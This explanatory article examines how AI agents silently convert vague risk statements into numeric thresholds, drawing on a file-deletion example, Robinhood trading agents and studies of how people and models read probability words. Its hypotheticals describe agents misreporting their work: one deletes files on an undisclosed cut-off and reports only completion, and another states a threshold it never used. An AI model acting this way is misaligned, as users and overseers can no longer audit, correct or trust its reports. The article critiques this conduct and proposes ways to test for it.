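# When an AI assistant silently turns a vague risk statement into a number

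## How a vague risk statement becomes a threshold

People who give an AI assistant a task often describe in ordinary words how much risk they will accept, using risk statements such as "a small risk is fine" or "don't take chances with this one". An assistant that only gives advice can answer in equally loose terms, but an agent, an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task through a series of actions, has to act on the statement.

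Suppose a user asks an agent to clear old files and adds that "a small risk of losing something is fine". The agent estimates the chance that the user will need each file again and deletes every file for which that chance is less than 5%. It reports that the job is done but doesn't mention the 5% threshold. The user never gave that number, doesn't know the agent chose it, and has no particular reason to ask.

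The 5% is a threshold, the level of risk at which a system switches from acting to not acting. It is also the agent's numeric reading of the risk statement, the threshold the agent took the words to mean. A system makes a hidden commitment when it acts on one numeric reading without telling the user that it chose one.

### Why the agent needs a line at all

The agent can't be faulted for using a number, because even an agent that respected the vagueness of the request would have needed one. It has to either delete or keep each file, including the borderline cases of "small" that a speaker can leave unsettled.

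If the agent has behaved consistently, its threshold lies somewhere between the riskiest file it deleted and the safest file it kept, even if nobody wrote it down. An agent that refuses to delete anything has a threshold of zero. An erratic agent, which deletes one file with a 6% chance of being needed and keeps another with a 3% chance, still has a threshold, but an imprecise one. If the agent asks the user what "small" means, the user sets the threshold instead.

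The request is an underspecified instruction, meaning it leaves open something the system must settle before it can act. Most requests are underspecified to some degree, and people routinely fill such gaps for each other. It is reasonable for the system to set a threshold, and 5% may even be a sensible one. But a reasonable listener could take "a small risk" to mean any of several thresholds, called the plausible range, and people disagree a good deal about where words like "small" fall. The problem arises when the system picks one threshold from that range without telling the user that others were plausible.

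### The value judgement inside the number

A little arithmetic brings out what the agent has assumed. Let *b* be the benefit of clearing a file that the user will never need: some disk space, a tidier folder. Let *L* be the net cost of deleting a file that the user does need. Keeping a file counts as zero. If the chance of need is *p*, then deleting brings the benefit *b* with probability 1 − *p* and the cost *L* with probability *p*, so the expected gain from deleting is

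(1 − *p*)*b* − *pL*.

Deleting is worthwhile when this is above zero, which means when *b* is greater than *p*(*b* + *L*), or

*p* < *b*/(*b* + *L*).

The right-hand side is the threshold, *t*, and it depends only on how bad a loss is compared with how good a clearance is. Anyone who knows *t* can therefore recover that ratio, because *L*/*b* = (1 − *t*)/*t*. At a threshold of 5%, the ratio is 0.95/0.05, or 19. An agent that deletes a file when the chance it is needed is below 5% is behaving as if losing one needed file were 19 times as bad as clearing one useless file is good.

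| Threshold | Implied cost of a lost file, in useless files cleared | A file with a 3% chance of need | A file with a 7% chance of need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | kept | kept |
| 5% | 19 | deleted | kept |
| 10% | 9 | deleted | deleted |

A person might mean any of these three thresholds by "small". The ratios beside them differ by a factor of eleven, but the choice looks minor because the thresholds are close together in percentage terms.

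The user never gave any of these ratios. Suppose that, if asked, the user would have said that one lost file cancels out the good of 50 cleared ones. The matching threshold is 1/51, just under 2%. If a file has a 4% chance of being needed, the agent's implied values give deleting it an expected gain of 0.96*b* and an expected loss of 0.04 × 19*b*, for a net gain of 0.2*b*. By the user's own values, the same deletion has a net expected loss of about 1.04*b*. Even if the agent estimated every chance perfectly, it would delete files with a chance between about 2% and 5% that the user would have refused to delete.

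The implication holds even if the agent made no value judgement and simply took 5% because it is a familiar number, which may well be what happened. A number taken from habit would have even less to do with what the files are worth to this user.

A more serious limitation is that the rule treats a one-in-twenty chance of a loss as exactly one-twentieth as bad as the loss, and adds gains and losses together across files. Some people have a few files that they would not put at risk for any amount of tidiness, so no single ratio or threshold is right for their whole drive. Even for someone who does weigh gains against losses, *b* and *L* differ from file to file. A 20-gigabyte video is more worth clearing than a short text note, and a signed contract is worse to lose than a screenshot. Applying a 5% threshold to every file assumes that *L* is always 19 times *b*.

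The agent also has to guess *p*, the chance that a file will be needed, from clues such as its name, its folder and when somebody last opened it. It can rarely tell 4% from 6% with clues like these. If it deletes at 4.9% and keeps at 5.1%, it is treating both its estimate and its cut-off as more exact than the evidence allows. Stating or using a number this way is called false precision.

### What else the words leave open

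Even if the user had said "5%", much would remain unsettled.

The harm the agent measured may not have been the one the user had in mind. The user spoke of *losing* something, but the agent measured the chance of *needing* it. A file that nobody will ever need is still lost once the agent deletes it, and some people would mind. The user also did not say whose need counts. If colleagues use the same folder, a file that is useless to the user may be one that somebody else opens every quarter.

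The phrase "a small risk" leaves severity just as open, since it can mean a small chance of a loss or a chance of a small loss. The same words from the same user could therefore reasonably support very different thresholds. If the agent moves files to a recycle bin from which the user can restore them, a mistake takes a few minutes to undo. With *L* at twice *b*, the rule allows deletion up to a 33% chance that the user will need the file. If the file is the only copy of a family photograph and *L* is 999 times *b*, the threshold drops to 0.1%.

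Whether a risk exceeds the threshold also depends on the time period. Suppose a user has a 0.5% chance of needing a file in any given month. Over one month, that is far below a 5% threshold. Over a year, if the months are independent, the chance of needing it at least once is about 5.8%, so the agent should keep it. The user didn't specify whether "needed" means this month, this year or ever.

Finally, the limit could apply to each file or to the whole clear-out. A threshold's scope is what the limit covers, such as one action, one task or a period of time. The agent in the example applied the full limit to each file. Two files that each have a 4% chance of being needed would both pass a 5% limit, but the chance that the user needs at least one of them is close to 8%, again assuming independence. A user who meant "a small risk that this job loses me anything" was describing a risk budget,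 which is a total limit on risk for a whole task, divided among its actions.

By the time the agent deletes the first file, it has silently chosen a harm, a severity, a period and a scope as well as a number. Even if its final message mentioned "5%", the user would still have to guess the other four.

### Where the number sits

How easily anyone could discover the commitment depends on the form it takes. There are three.

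The number may appear in code or in a tool argument. For example, the agent may write a script containing a condition such as `p_needed < 0.05`, or pass 0.05 to a deletion tool as a setting. This form is the easiest to inspect because the number stays in a file or log that a developer can search, though a user who never opens the log won't see it. The threshold can also be implicit. A script that deletes files nobody has opened for 365 days contains no probability, but the age limit still corresponds to some level of risk, whether or not the agent worked out what that level is.

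The number may appear only in the model's reasoning, the text that many current models write before they act. For example, an agent may write there that it will treat "small" as under five per cent, then give the user a list of files to delete that doesn't mention the cut-off. Whether the user can find the cut-off depends on whether the product shows the reasoning, summarises it or discards it. Even a user who can read it can't be sure that the agent used it to choose the files, because a model may not follow the rule it wrote down.

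In the last form, the agent never writes a number. It goes through the files one by one, and an observer who later compares the deleted files with the kept ones finds that the agent switched from deleting to keeping at a risk of around 5%. That inferred figure is the revealed threshold, and an agent has one whether or not it ever writes a number. Calling it a "commitment" stretches the word a little, because the 5% is the observer's description and may not correspond to anything inside the system, though the files are deleted either way. This form is also hard to fix by telling the agent to disclose its number, because it may not have one, and if a user asks afterwards, it can easily give a plausible figure that it never used.

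A hidden commitment in any of these forms causes three harms. The user cannot audit or correct a choice they do not know the agent made. If the number does surface, it can distort later judgements through anchoring, the tendency of estimates to stay close to a number already seen. For example, a 5% left in a log or a summary can become the starting point for people and systems that had no part in choosing it. Finally, the agent applies its threshold repeatedly, so a small error on one file can add up to a large one over a thousand.

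### The same problem with money in it

On 27 May 2026 Robinhood (2026), a US brokerage for individual investors, let customers connect outside AI agents to its trading platform. On 29 September Robinhood (2026) announced agents built into its own app for eligible US customers. By then more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents to trade in, and agents were using the company's tools almost 30 million times a day. Not all of these uses were trades, since the tools in Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* include ones for looking up prices and checking balances. In the Fortune article *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, Roberts (2026) put the firm's customer base at roughly 29 million and described a demonstration in which the user picked an OpenAI or Anthropic model and gave it instructions in plain English.

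Some instructions to a trading agent already include a threshold. One sample prompt in Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* is to buy $100 of a stock whenever its price falls by 2% or more in a day, which leaves the agent little to interpret. Another is for a portfolio of little-known companies across the AI supply chain. If a customer adds "a small risk is fine" to that prompt, the agent has to decide how much to put into each company and how large a loss, over what period, counts as small.

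Customers of Robinhood's built-in agents can approve each trade by hand. This setting appears during setup and is on by default, but the customer can switch it off at any time. Outside agents can trade without confirmation if the customer has told them to act without asking, and the comparison site Finder reported that Robinhood was still rolling out trade approvals for them. Without approvals, customers mostly learn about trades afterward, through a message for each trade and a live activity feed, though they can disconnect the agent with one tap. Robinhood also plans a feature called Loops, which will let a customer turn a strategy into a standing instruction that the agent carries out repeatedly, around the clock. If that strategy included a vague risk statement, the agent would apply the same numeric interpretation of it for as long as the Loop ran.

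Customer approval is a safeguard, but an order that shows which stock to trade and how much of it need not show the threshold that made the amount seem acceptable. A customer could approve twenty sensible-looking trades without learning that the agent had taken "small" to mean a one-in-ten chance of losing a third of the money. The agent can trade only with the funds in the separate account, so the customer has chosen a limit on the amount at stake, but that limit doesn't specify how the agent should treat risk below it.

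Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*, the page that advertises the built-in agents, warns that agents can "misinterpret instructions", disclaims responsibility for losses from their decisions, and has the customer assume all risk for the orders they place. Roberts, however, found it unclear who would be liable if something went wrong, and LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) notes that a firm's contract terms do not settle the regulatory questions. FINRA, which regulates US brokerages, has warned that agents may go beyond what a user intended and make decisions that are hard to follow, according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*.

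This evidence shows that a hidden commitment in this setting would cost someone money, and who would lose it, but it doesn't measure how trading agents read risk statements. The mistake would also be hard to contest. If a trade looks wrong, Robinhood offers to have its support team compare what the customer asked for with what the agent did. That works well for an instruction to buy $100 of a stock, but if the customer said "a small risk is fine", trades based on a 1% threshold and a 10% threshold could both pass.

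## How much people and models disagree about risk words

Whether "small" could fairly mean both 1% and 10% depends on how people use such words. Researchers have asked people to put numbers on them since at least the 1960s. Most of that work covers words for how likely an event is, such as "unlikely" or "possible". These words are similar to risk statements, but they don't express how much risk the speaker is willing to accept.

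### The numbers people attach to words

*Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) combined 20 studies of 52 expressions. The respondents were mainly students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. For most expressions, the average number varied only modestly between studies. Mosteller and Youtz also found that modifiers such as "very" roughly halve the distance to the nearer end of the scale, so if "likely" means 70%, "very likely" means about 85%.

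A table of averages may not be enough for an assistant's designer, because groups can agree on average while their members disagree badly. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of lay people in health settings, and its figures show variation both between group averages and among individuals.

| Word | Average across studies | Lowest and highest study average | Lowest and highest individual answer |
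|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10% | 7% to 21% | 0% to 80% |
| Unlikely | 18% | 13% to 27% | 0% to 85% |
| Common | 59% | 34% to 71% | 10% to 100% |
| Very likely | 84% | 75% to 93% | 20% to 100% |

The last column exaggerates the disagreement, since one confused respondent can set an extreme, and only four studies reported individual ranges. Standard deviations are a fairer guide. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people, about half of them Australian, sentences from US intelligence reports. Their best estimates had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points for "unlikely" and "very unlikely", against about 13 for "likely" and "very likely". One explanation the researchers offer is that people notice events that happen more than events that don't, so they get less practice judging unlikely ones. The wider spread for unlikely events is a problem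 for risk statements, because people who say how much risk they will accept are usually talking about low probabilities.

"Possible" is the main exception to the agreement between averages. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) reports that answers for it have two peaks, one near zero and one near 50. Presumably some people hear "it could conceivably happen" and others hear "it may or may not". The overall average, about 37, falls between the two groups and describes neither well.

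Publishing official definitions of risk words helps, but many readers still interpret the words differently. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave 223 volunteers sentences from the 2007 report of the UN's climate panel, which defines "very likely" as above 90% and "very unlikely" as below 10%. A quarter of the readers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Among readers who could consult the official table, only 13.5% of the ranges they gave for the four main terms fell wholly inside the official ones, compared with 6.1% among those without the table. Confusing sentences may partly explain these results, since half of those with a negative term contained a second negative.

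Definitions work better when they appear right beside the word. In the experiment by Wintle and colleagues, the overlap between readers' ranges and the official ones was 32% with no guidance, 39% with a link to a table, and 66% with the numbers in brackets after the word. Fewer than half of the people who had the link opened it. Writing "small means under 5%" somewhere in the documentation therefore does very little to change what users mean by "small".

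Each person may interpret a risk word consistently. Budescu and colleagues found that each reader gave a word much the same value across different sentences, and several reviews cited in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* support this finding, although other studies find that context changes a person's reading. If the reviews are right, an assistant could in principle learn what one user means by these words, but not from a table of averages across people.

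*Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey in which 94 people in the United States rated 14 expressions of uncertainty in steps of five points. On average, the most popular answer for an expression accounted for 27.6% of responses. Even a table that assigned each expression its most popular number would therefore match a randomly chosen person's answer only about that often.

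### What models do with the same words

Belem and colleagues gave the same task to ten models, including GPT-4 and an early Gemini. The models read statements like "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and had to state how probable Maria thought it was. Gemini's answers matched a random person's 25.4% of the time, close to the highest rate possible, while individual people matched one another only 17.6% of the time. Seven of the ten models matched people's answers more often than the average individual did. They did so by staying near the most common human answer, which doesn't help a user who uses these words in an unusual way.

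The same researchers then used true and false trivia statements. The models should have ignored whether a statement was true, since the question was still about the speaker's belief. But the six best models gave numbers averaging 7 points lower when the statement was false, and for "possible" the gap was 49.5 points. People showed a much smaller difference. These models are now old, and the figures may not carry over to current ones. The same effect would be a worry in an agent, because one that has already classified a folder as junk might assign a lower number to "a small risk" than one that hasn't. Belem and colleagues did not test this.

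In August 2026, Petridis and colleagues published a broader comparison of 19 models, from small open-weight ones such as Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They used eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", and took Mosteller and Youtz's averages as the human benchmark. In the basic test, they gave a model one expression and told it to answer with a single whole number from 0 to 100. Each model answered ten times per expression.

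As a group, the models ranked the words in the same order as people and almost exactly matched the human figures for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest gap between models and people was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and about 37 for people. Not all of that 14-point gap is error, because the human average combines people who answered near 50 with people who answered near zero. An answer of 51 matches the first group but not the second.

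The models also assign higher probabilities than people do to most of the other words. For "likely" and "unlikely", the human averages add up to 85 and the model averages to about 96, so the models are roughly five points higher per word. The shift may be larger for negative words, but the difference averaged only 2.1 points, and Petridis and colleagues call it suggestive. If the same tendency held for risk statements, agents would take slightly more risk than users intended. Five points is small next to the standard deviation of 21 among people, so even a model with no average bias would misinterpret many individual users.

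When a second test asked for a short explanation along with the number, most models gave more consistent answers across repeated runs, but they disagreed more with one another. Some of the smaller models, such as Qwen-14B and Llama3-8B, also moved further from the human figures for "possible" and "probable". This test is probably closer than the first to how an agent works when it reasons before acting. A user who repeats a request and gets the same result may conclude that the assistant has understood, even though a different model would have given a different number just as consistently.

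Asking models to explain their answers did not make every answer more consistent. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 gave nearly the same answers each time for most words, but their answers for "possible" varied much more when they had to explain them, perhaps because the explanations brought out both of the word's meanings. GPT-5.4-nano sometimes reasoned that "impossible" meant 50%, and once 90%. GPT-OSS-20B sometimes answered a different question, estimating how often the text of the prompt itself would occur, so it gave "almost certain" a probability of 1%.

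In the third test, a model received a random number from 0 to 100 and named a word for it, then turned that word back into a number in a separate query. Over 150 of these round trips, the average error was 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 15 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. A model with a limited vocabulary can't avoid some error. If it uses *k* evenly spaced numbers, each one covers a stretch of 100/*k* points, and a random point in that stretch is on average a quarter of its width, or 25/*k* points, from the middle. GPT-5.5 used 15 numbers, so its vocabulary accounts for only 1.7 of the 4.5 points. Four of the smaller models had average errors above 25 points, which is the error a model would get by always answering 50.

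This kind of conversion happens whenever one agent describes a limit in words and another has to apply it. An error of four or five points hardly matters around 60%, but it is as large as the entire threshold in the file-clearing example. The test provides little information about the low end of the scale, since on average only about three of the 30 numbers drawn would be below 10. Like the other tests, it also used only one wording for each prompt.

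Developers can also build a fixed vocabulary into a model. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, trained models to hedge their answers according to a table in which "possible" covers 40% to 55%. The table governs the wording of the models' answers rather than their interpretation of users, but it doesn't account for people who take "possible" to mean a probability near zero.

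### When the words set a limit

A user who says "a small risk of loss is fine" is giving permission, while a forecaster who says "a loss is unlikely" is estimating how likely a loss is. The experiments above did not measure how much risk anyone would permit.

When someone uses a risk word to give permission, the listener needs to know the highest probability the word covers, but most of the figures above are best estimates from around the middle of the range. Budescu and colleagues also asked readers for the lowest and highest values that fit each word. Among readers who saw no numbers in the text, the typical range was 29 percentage points wide for "unlikely" and 23 for "very unlikely". Someone whose best estimate for a word is 15% may therefore also accept it for a much higher risk.

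Stakes make a bigger difference because they change how much risk is acceptable. They hardly change what a likelihood word means. In the review by Andreadis and colleagues, people put a "rare" severe event at about 10% and a "rare" mild one at about 14%, with so few studies that the gap could be noise. In the file-clearing example, the acceptable risk fell several hundredfold once a mistake could not be undone. An assistant could therefore know exactly what probability each word means and still misjudge the acceptable risk.

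Verbal scales for medicines are somewhat closer to risk statements, since patients use them to decide whether to take a drug. The European Commission's guidelines reserve "rare" for side effects with a probability between 0.01% and 0.1%, and "common" for 1% to 10%. In the table, lay readers' average estimates are 10% for "rare" and 59% for "common". *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* reports that, among 120 patients taking statins, the mean estimate for a "rare" side effect was 18%, compared with 2.1% when the information came as numbers. Patients also differ from the official scale when they choose the word themselves. In *Risk communication in clinical trials*, 45% called a frequency of 1 in 200 "common" and only 29% picked the official word, "uncommon".

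Suppose a user tells an agent that "a rare failure is fine". An agent that follows the drug-label meaning of "rare" will accept a risk of at most 0.1%, and one that follows the lay average will accept up to 10%. Both readings have published sources. By the formula for *L*/*b*, the first agent treats a failure as 999 times as bad as a success is good, and the second treats it as 9 times as bad.

Usher-Smith, Silarova and colleagues (2017), in *Responses to provision of personalised cancer risk information*, showed 27 people in Cambridge, England, their estimated ten-year risks of various cancers and asked what would count as a high risk for them. Answers ranged from 0.5% to 60%. The most common were 10%, 20%, 5% and 1%, all round numbers, and over half of the participants were unclear about why they had chosen theirs. One called it "the number that just came into my head". Another reasoned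 that nobody would cross a road if crossing went wrong one time in a hundred. Participants who could link their figure to something specific tended to give lower figures.

This group was small and well educated, and people may call a risk "high" when it starts to worry them, even if they would still accept it. But their answers about the same kind of harm over the same ten years differed by a factor of 120.

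### Whether the user has a threshold to find

If so many people can't say where their number came from, there may be no definite number behind a vague risk statement for an assistant to find. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether there is one, and what it means to call a numeric reading "wrong" depends on who is right.

The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that a vague word has a precise boundary that nobody knows. *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials* (Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues, 2025) adopts this view to model words like "recently", and uses height to illustrate the problem behind it, which also arises for risk. A 1% risk is small, let's say, and adding a thousandth of a percentage point never seems to turn a small risk into one that isn't small. But if it never does, enough additions would make a 100% risk small too.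 Ordinary logic therefore requires one of those additions to cross a boundary. Williamson argues that we can't know where the boundary is because it depends on countless details of how people use the word, and a slight change in usage would move it without anyone noticing. Critics find it hard to believe that such inconsistent usage could set the boundary at 4.7% rather than 4.8%.

On Williamson's view, an agent that takes "small" to mean 5% is wrong unless 5% happens to be the word's exact boundary, so almost every numeric reading is wrong. Because nobody could show how far off a reading is, exact correctness is a useless standard for judging an assistant. A tester could still check whether the agent's confidence in its number was reasonable.

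The philosopher Kit Fine argues that "small" can be made precise in many admissible ways, with no hidden boundary that is the correct one. A claim is true if it holds on all of them, false if it fails on all of them, and otherwise neither. If the admissible cut-offs run from 1% to 10%, it is true that a 0.5% risk is small, false that a 20% risk is small, and neither true nor false that a 4% risk is small. It is still true that every risk is either small or not small, because that holds wherever one draws the line. Kenneweg and colleagues object that the theory doesn't settle where the boundaries lie. The edges of the admissible range are also vague, so the same problem arises there.

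This account fits the idea of a plausible range well. An agent that uses 5% has made an allowable choice, while one that uses 30% has misread the user. But if the first agent reports that the user asked for a 5% limit, the report is false, because nothing in the user's words favoured 5% over 8%.

Both philosophers are concerned with the word "small", but a user could understand the word perfectly and still not have decided how much risk to take with these particular files. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic argued that people often form a preference only when asked for it, and that the form of the question affects the answer. Their best-known evidence comes from pairs of bets. Many people chose a bet with a good chance of a modest win over one with a poor chance of a large win, yet put a higher price on the second. If they had been consulting a settled preference, they should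 have put the higher price on the bet they chose.

The Cambridge interviews are consistent with this view but don't prove it, because people can hold firm limits they can't justify. Someone who would never risk the only copy of a family photograph surely had that limit before any researcher or assistant asked. People seem more likely to construct a preference when asked about ordinary files, where experience gives them no reason to favour 3% over 8%.

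The user has no existing threshold for those files, so a 5% reading can't misreport one. The reading can still be wrong if the user would reject it after seeing which files it would delete. That test is imperfect, since the way the assistant presents the files may influence the user's verdict. But an agent that silently applies 5% never gives the user a chance to form a view, and nobody can then defend the number as an interpretation of what the user wanted.

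## Measuring the threshold a system acts on

In the file-clearing example, the user sees only a message that the job is done. A developer or tester can learn more by reading the agent's logs and rerunning it on files they have prepared. They should look for a written number first, then measure the agent's behaviour whether or not they find one.

### Searching for a written number

Besides code and tool arguments, an agent may write a threshold into configuration files, notes to other agents or a stored profile of the user. Notes and profiles need particular care because they outlast the decision that produced them. If the agent records "accepts a 5% risk of loss" in a profile, it is storing a guess about one folder as a lasting fact about the user.

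A search for percentages alone will miss implicit thresholds such as "importance score below 3 out of 10". A round figure in a script, such as 5%, is weak evidence that the agent worked it out from the files, because models may choose round figures anyway. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) had four OpenAI models build investment portfolios without web search. Between 89% and 100% of the percentages the models chose were multiples of 5, although nothing in the prompt required round figures.

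The tester should also track the user's words through each step, because an early step may turn "a small risk is fine" into a list of candidate files and pass on only the list. Finding a number in the right place shows that the agent wrote it but not that the agent used it, since a script can define a limit that no later line uses.

### Measuring what the agent does

To measure the revealed threshold, the tester keeps the risk statement fixed and varies the chance of harm. The test files differ only in how likely the user is to need them, and each file's description gives that chance, for example "users reopened 3 of 100 files like this within a year". The agent handles each file many times, each time in a fresh session so earlier decisions can't influence later ones. The revealed threshold is the chance at which the agent deletes the file in half of the runs. The tester then repeats the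 test with other wordings, with other starting states and with no risk statement.

These invented results show how many times out of 20 the agent deleted each file:

| Chance of need | "A small risk is fine" | "A tiny risk is fine" | No risk statement | "A small risk is fine", disk nearly full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 3% | 19 | 19 | 18 | 20 |
| 5% | 14 | 13 | 14 | 19 |
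| 7% | 6 | 7 | 6 | 16 |
| 10% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 15% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **Revealed threshold** | **6%** | **6%** | **6%** | **10%** |

In the "small risk" column, deletions fall from 14 at a 5% chance to 6 at a 7% chance, so a straight line between them passes 10 at about 6%. With 20 runs per file, random variation alone could move that figure by about 0.7 percentage points either way.

The agent's threshold is 6% for "a small risk", for "tiny" and for no risk statement, so 6% is its default and the user's words had no effect. Because 6% looks like a sensible reading of "a small risk", a tester who left out the column without a risk statement would have missed this.

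When the disk is nearly full, the threshold rises to 10%. Some increase may be right, since clearing a file is worth more when space is short. By the formula for *L*/*b*, the agent now treats the harm of a lost file as 9 times the benefit of a clearance, down from about 16 times. The user might agree with that change, but the agent made it without asking.

Finally, the tester asks the agent what threshold it used. Suppose it says 5% in all four conditions. That is close to the threshold it acted on in three of them and half the threshold it acted on in the other. Research on preferences in general, rather than on risk statements, gives reasons to measure stated and observed thresholds separately. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), a study of twenty models, points out that a model faces no consequences when it only states a preference, so the study required models to perform the tasks they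 chose. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that the size of the gap between stated and revealed preferences depends on how researchers elicit them. Its tests let models answer "equal" or "depends" to a moral dilemma and counted those answers separately. In the file test, the tester should likewise record "asked the user" and "did nothing" separately from "kept the file".

Some agents won't produce columns as tidy as these. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, fitted standard models of risk preference to the choices of six small open-weight LLMs, then tested them on held-out choices. The best fit predicted 94% of choices for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but only 60% for a small DeepSeek reasoning model. Guessing between the two options would get about 50%. If a fitted threshold can't predict an agent's choices on new files, the tester shouldn't report it as the agent's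 threshold.

### Vague words turned into numeric actions

The closest published test concerns words for how much to change something, not how much risk to accept. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (May 2026), Tabach had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, divide a simulated team's time among three tasks. The model received instructions such as "Architects should spend slightly more time on innovation" and had to respond by sending a number to a tool. Tabach tested ten intensity words, from "slightly" to "drastically", with 30 fresh runs for each combination of word and starting state. The full experiment had 6,620 runs, half at temperature 0 and half at 0.7, which makes outputs more random. The figures below are for temperature 0.

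When the prompt omitted the current allocation, the ten words produced only five different median outputs. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all gave 50%. The five strongest words gave 60%, 65% or 70%. "Moderately" gave 45%, less than "slightly", perhaps because the model treated it as advice to be moderate. When the prompt specified an exact number, the output was that number, so the tool was passing figures on correctly.

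Tabach suggests that 50% may be a hedge when the model is uncertain how large a change to make. The model may also respond with 50% to any request for more innovation. The experiment had no condition without an intensity word, so it can't separate these explanations.

In another set of runs, the prompt gave the current allocation, which ranged from 0% to 89%. This starting allocation accounted for 78% of the variation in the ranking of outputs, and the word for 8%. These figures come from separate tests and aren't shares of one total, but overall the starting allocation mattered about ten times as much as the word. When the starting allocation was 25% or less, though, the word mattered about five times as much as the starting allocation. Between 32% and 75%, the starting allocation mattered about 14 times as much as the word.

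The ten-to-one ratio also understates the effect of the words, because it describes the final allocation, and any increase from 75% has to end above 75%. A system that always added 5 points for "slightly" and 10 for "substantially" would also end at a level that depended mostly on where it started. The size of the change is better evidence of the words' effect. The stronger words led to allocations about 40 points higher than the weaker ones when the starting allocation was 0% or 5%, but all ten words led to 80% when it was 75%.

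At 89%, the model made no change in 121 of 300 runs. It always made small increases for the five weakest words and never acted on "considerably", "substantially" or "significantly". It acted on "dramatically" in 1 of 30 runs and on "drastically", which most people would treat as a synonym, in 28 of 30, usually going close to the maximum.

The outputs were more scattered at the higher temperature, but the main patterns remained. The ten words had six different medians among them, and the model made no change in 103 of the 300 runs that began at 89%.

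This result comes from one model in one artificial setting, and every instruction asked for an increase. Tabach also chose the order of the words and did not compare the model with people, who might group the words in much the same way. If risk words worked like these, a user who replaced "a small risk" with "a tiny risk" to make an agent more cautious might not change its behavior, but nobody appears to have tested that.

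### Separating perceived risk from the decision

In the invented test, each description told the agent how likely the user was to need the file. An agent doing real work has to estimate that chance itself. If it deletes an important contract, an observer can't tell whether the agent accepts high risks or failed to notice this one.

Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, measured the two separately in July 2026. They tested 100 people and six models from different developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and GPT-5.2. Each flew a simulated drone through wind, assigned priorities to simulated patients and divided money among assets of different volatility. They rated the danger from 0 to 100, and the researchers placed their decisions in five categories, from most cautious to most aggressive. For each model and task, the researchers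 then fitted the curve

logit P(*Y* ≤ *k* | *x*) = *θₖ* − *βx*.

Here *x* is the perceived danger, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and *Y* is the category of the decision, where 1 is the most cautious. The slope *β* describes how strongly decisions respond to perceived danger. Each *θₖ* helps locate the boundary between category *k* and the next one up. A decision is equally likely to fall on either side of that boundary when *x* = *θₖ*/*β*, which is a revealed threshold expressed in the model's own estimate of the danger. An agent that can only delete or keep has a single boundary.

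Most of the models were consistent within a task. At similar levels of perceived danger, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made its most common decision in 99.7% of trials on average, and Grok 4 in 80.3%. Five of the six models kept almost the same order from cautious to aggressive in all three tasks. Grok 4 was the most aggressive with the drone and the most cautious in the other two tasks. Six models is a small sample for a ranking, and the agreement between tasks was perfect only without Grok 4. In the drone task, the danger rating came after the flight, so a collision could have influenced it.

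The thresholds differed from task to task even when the order of the models stayed the same. A tester who finds a 6% threshold for files can't assume the same agent will use 6% for trades.

The prompts that Sun and colleagues published contain no user risk statement, so these results describe the models' defaults. People ranged from very cautious to very aggressive, while the models fell in a narrow band near the human average. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) had models choose between assets with different returns and risks, and found that every model tested was risk averse, to a degree that varied by developer. If an agent falls back on its default when a risk statement is vague, it will suit people near the average but misjudge unusually cautious or bold users, who have the most reason to mention risk.

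Blunt labels can move a model away from its default. In *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, Cho, Bae and Kim (2026) had three older models, including GPT-4o, complete an investor questionnaire as a "risk-averse", "risk-neutral" or "risk-seeking" person. Average risk scores were about 10 for "risk-averse", about 20 for "risk-neutral" and between 34 and 39 for "risk-seeking". However, the models were answering a questionnaire rather than acting on someone's behalf, and "a small risk is fine" is much less definite than "risk-seeking".

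### Audits of financial advice

Financial advice offers more direct evidence, since clients say how much risk they will take and the model answers with a percentage. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested seven then-current models in October 2026, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. It used 800 real households from a US survey that asked people in 2007 and again in 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take. The four answers ranged from "substantial" risks to none, and 41% of households in the survey changed their answer. The researchers gave each model the same household twice, changing only that answer, and asked what share of the household's financial assets should be in stocks.

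Among households whose answer had changed, the recommended share moved by 24 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Across all 800 households, the average was 10 to 16 points. Repeating the same prompt moved the share by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, so randomness in the models explains little of the effect. Three rewordings of the prompt changed the average movement by no more than 2.5 points.

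Bakshi and colleagues also described 100 other households to the models eleven times each, once for every answer on a scale from 0 to 10. Each extra point raised the recommended share of stocks by 5.3 to 7.8 percentage points, depending on the model. At an answer of 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks for any of the 100 households, whatever their age or wealth. Varying the answer this way shows what share of stocks a model recommends for each possible answer, while a client sees only the recommendation for the answer they gave.

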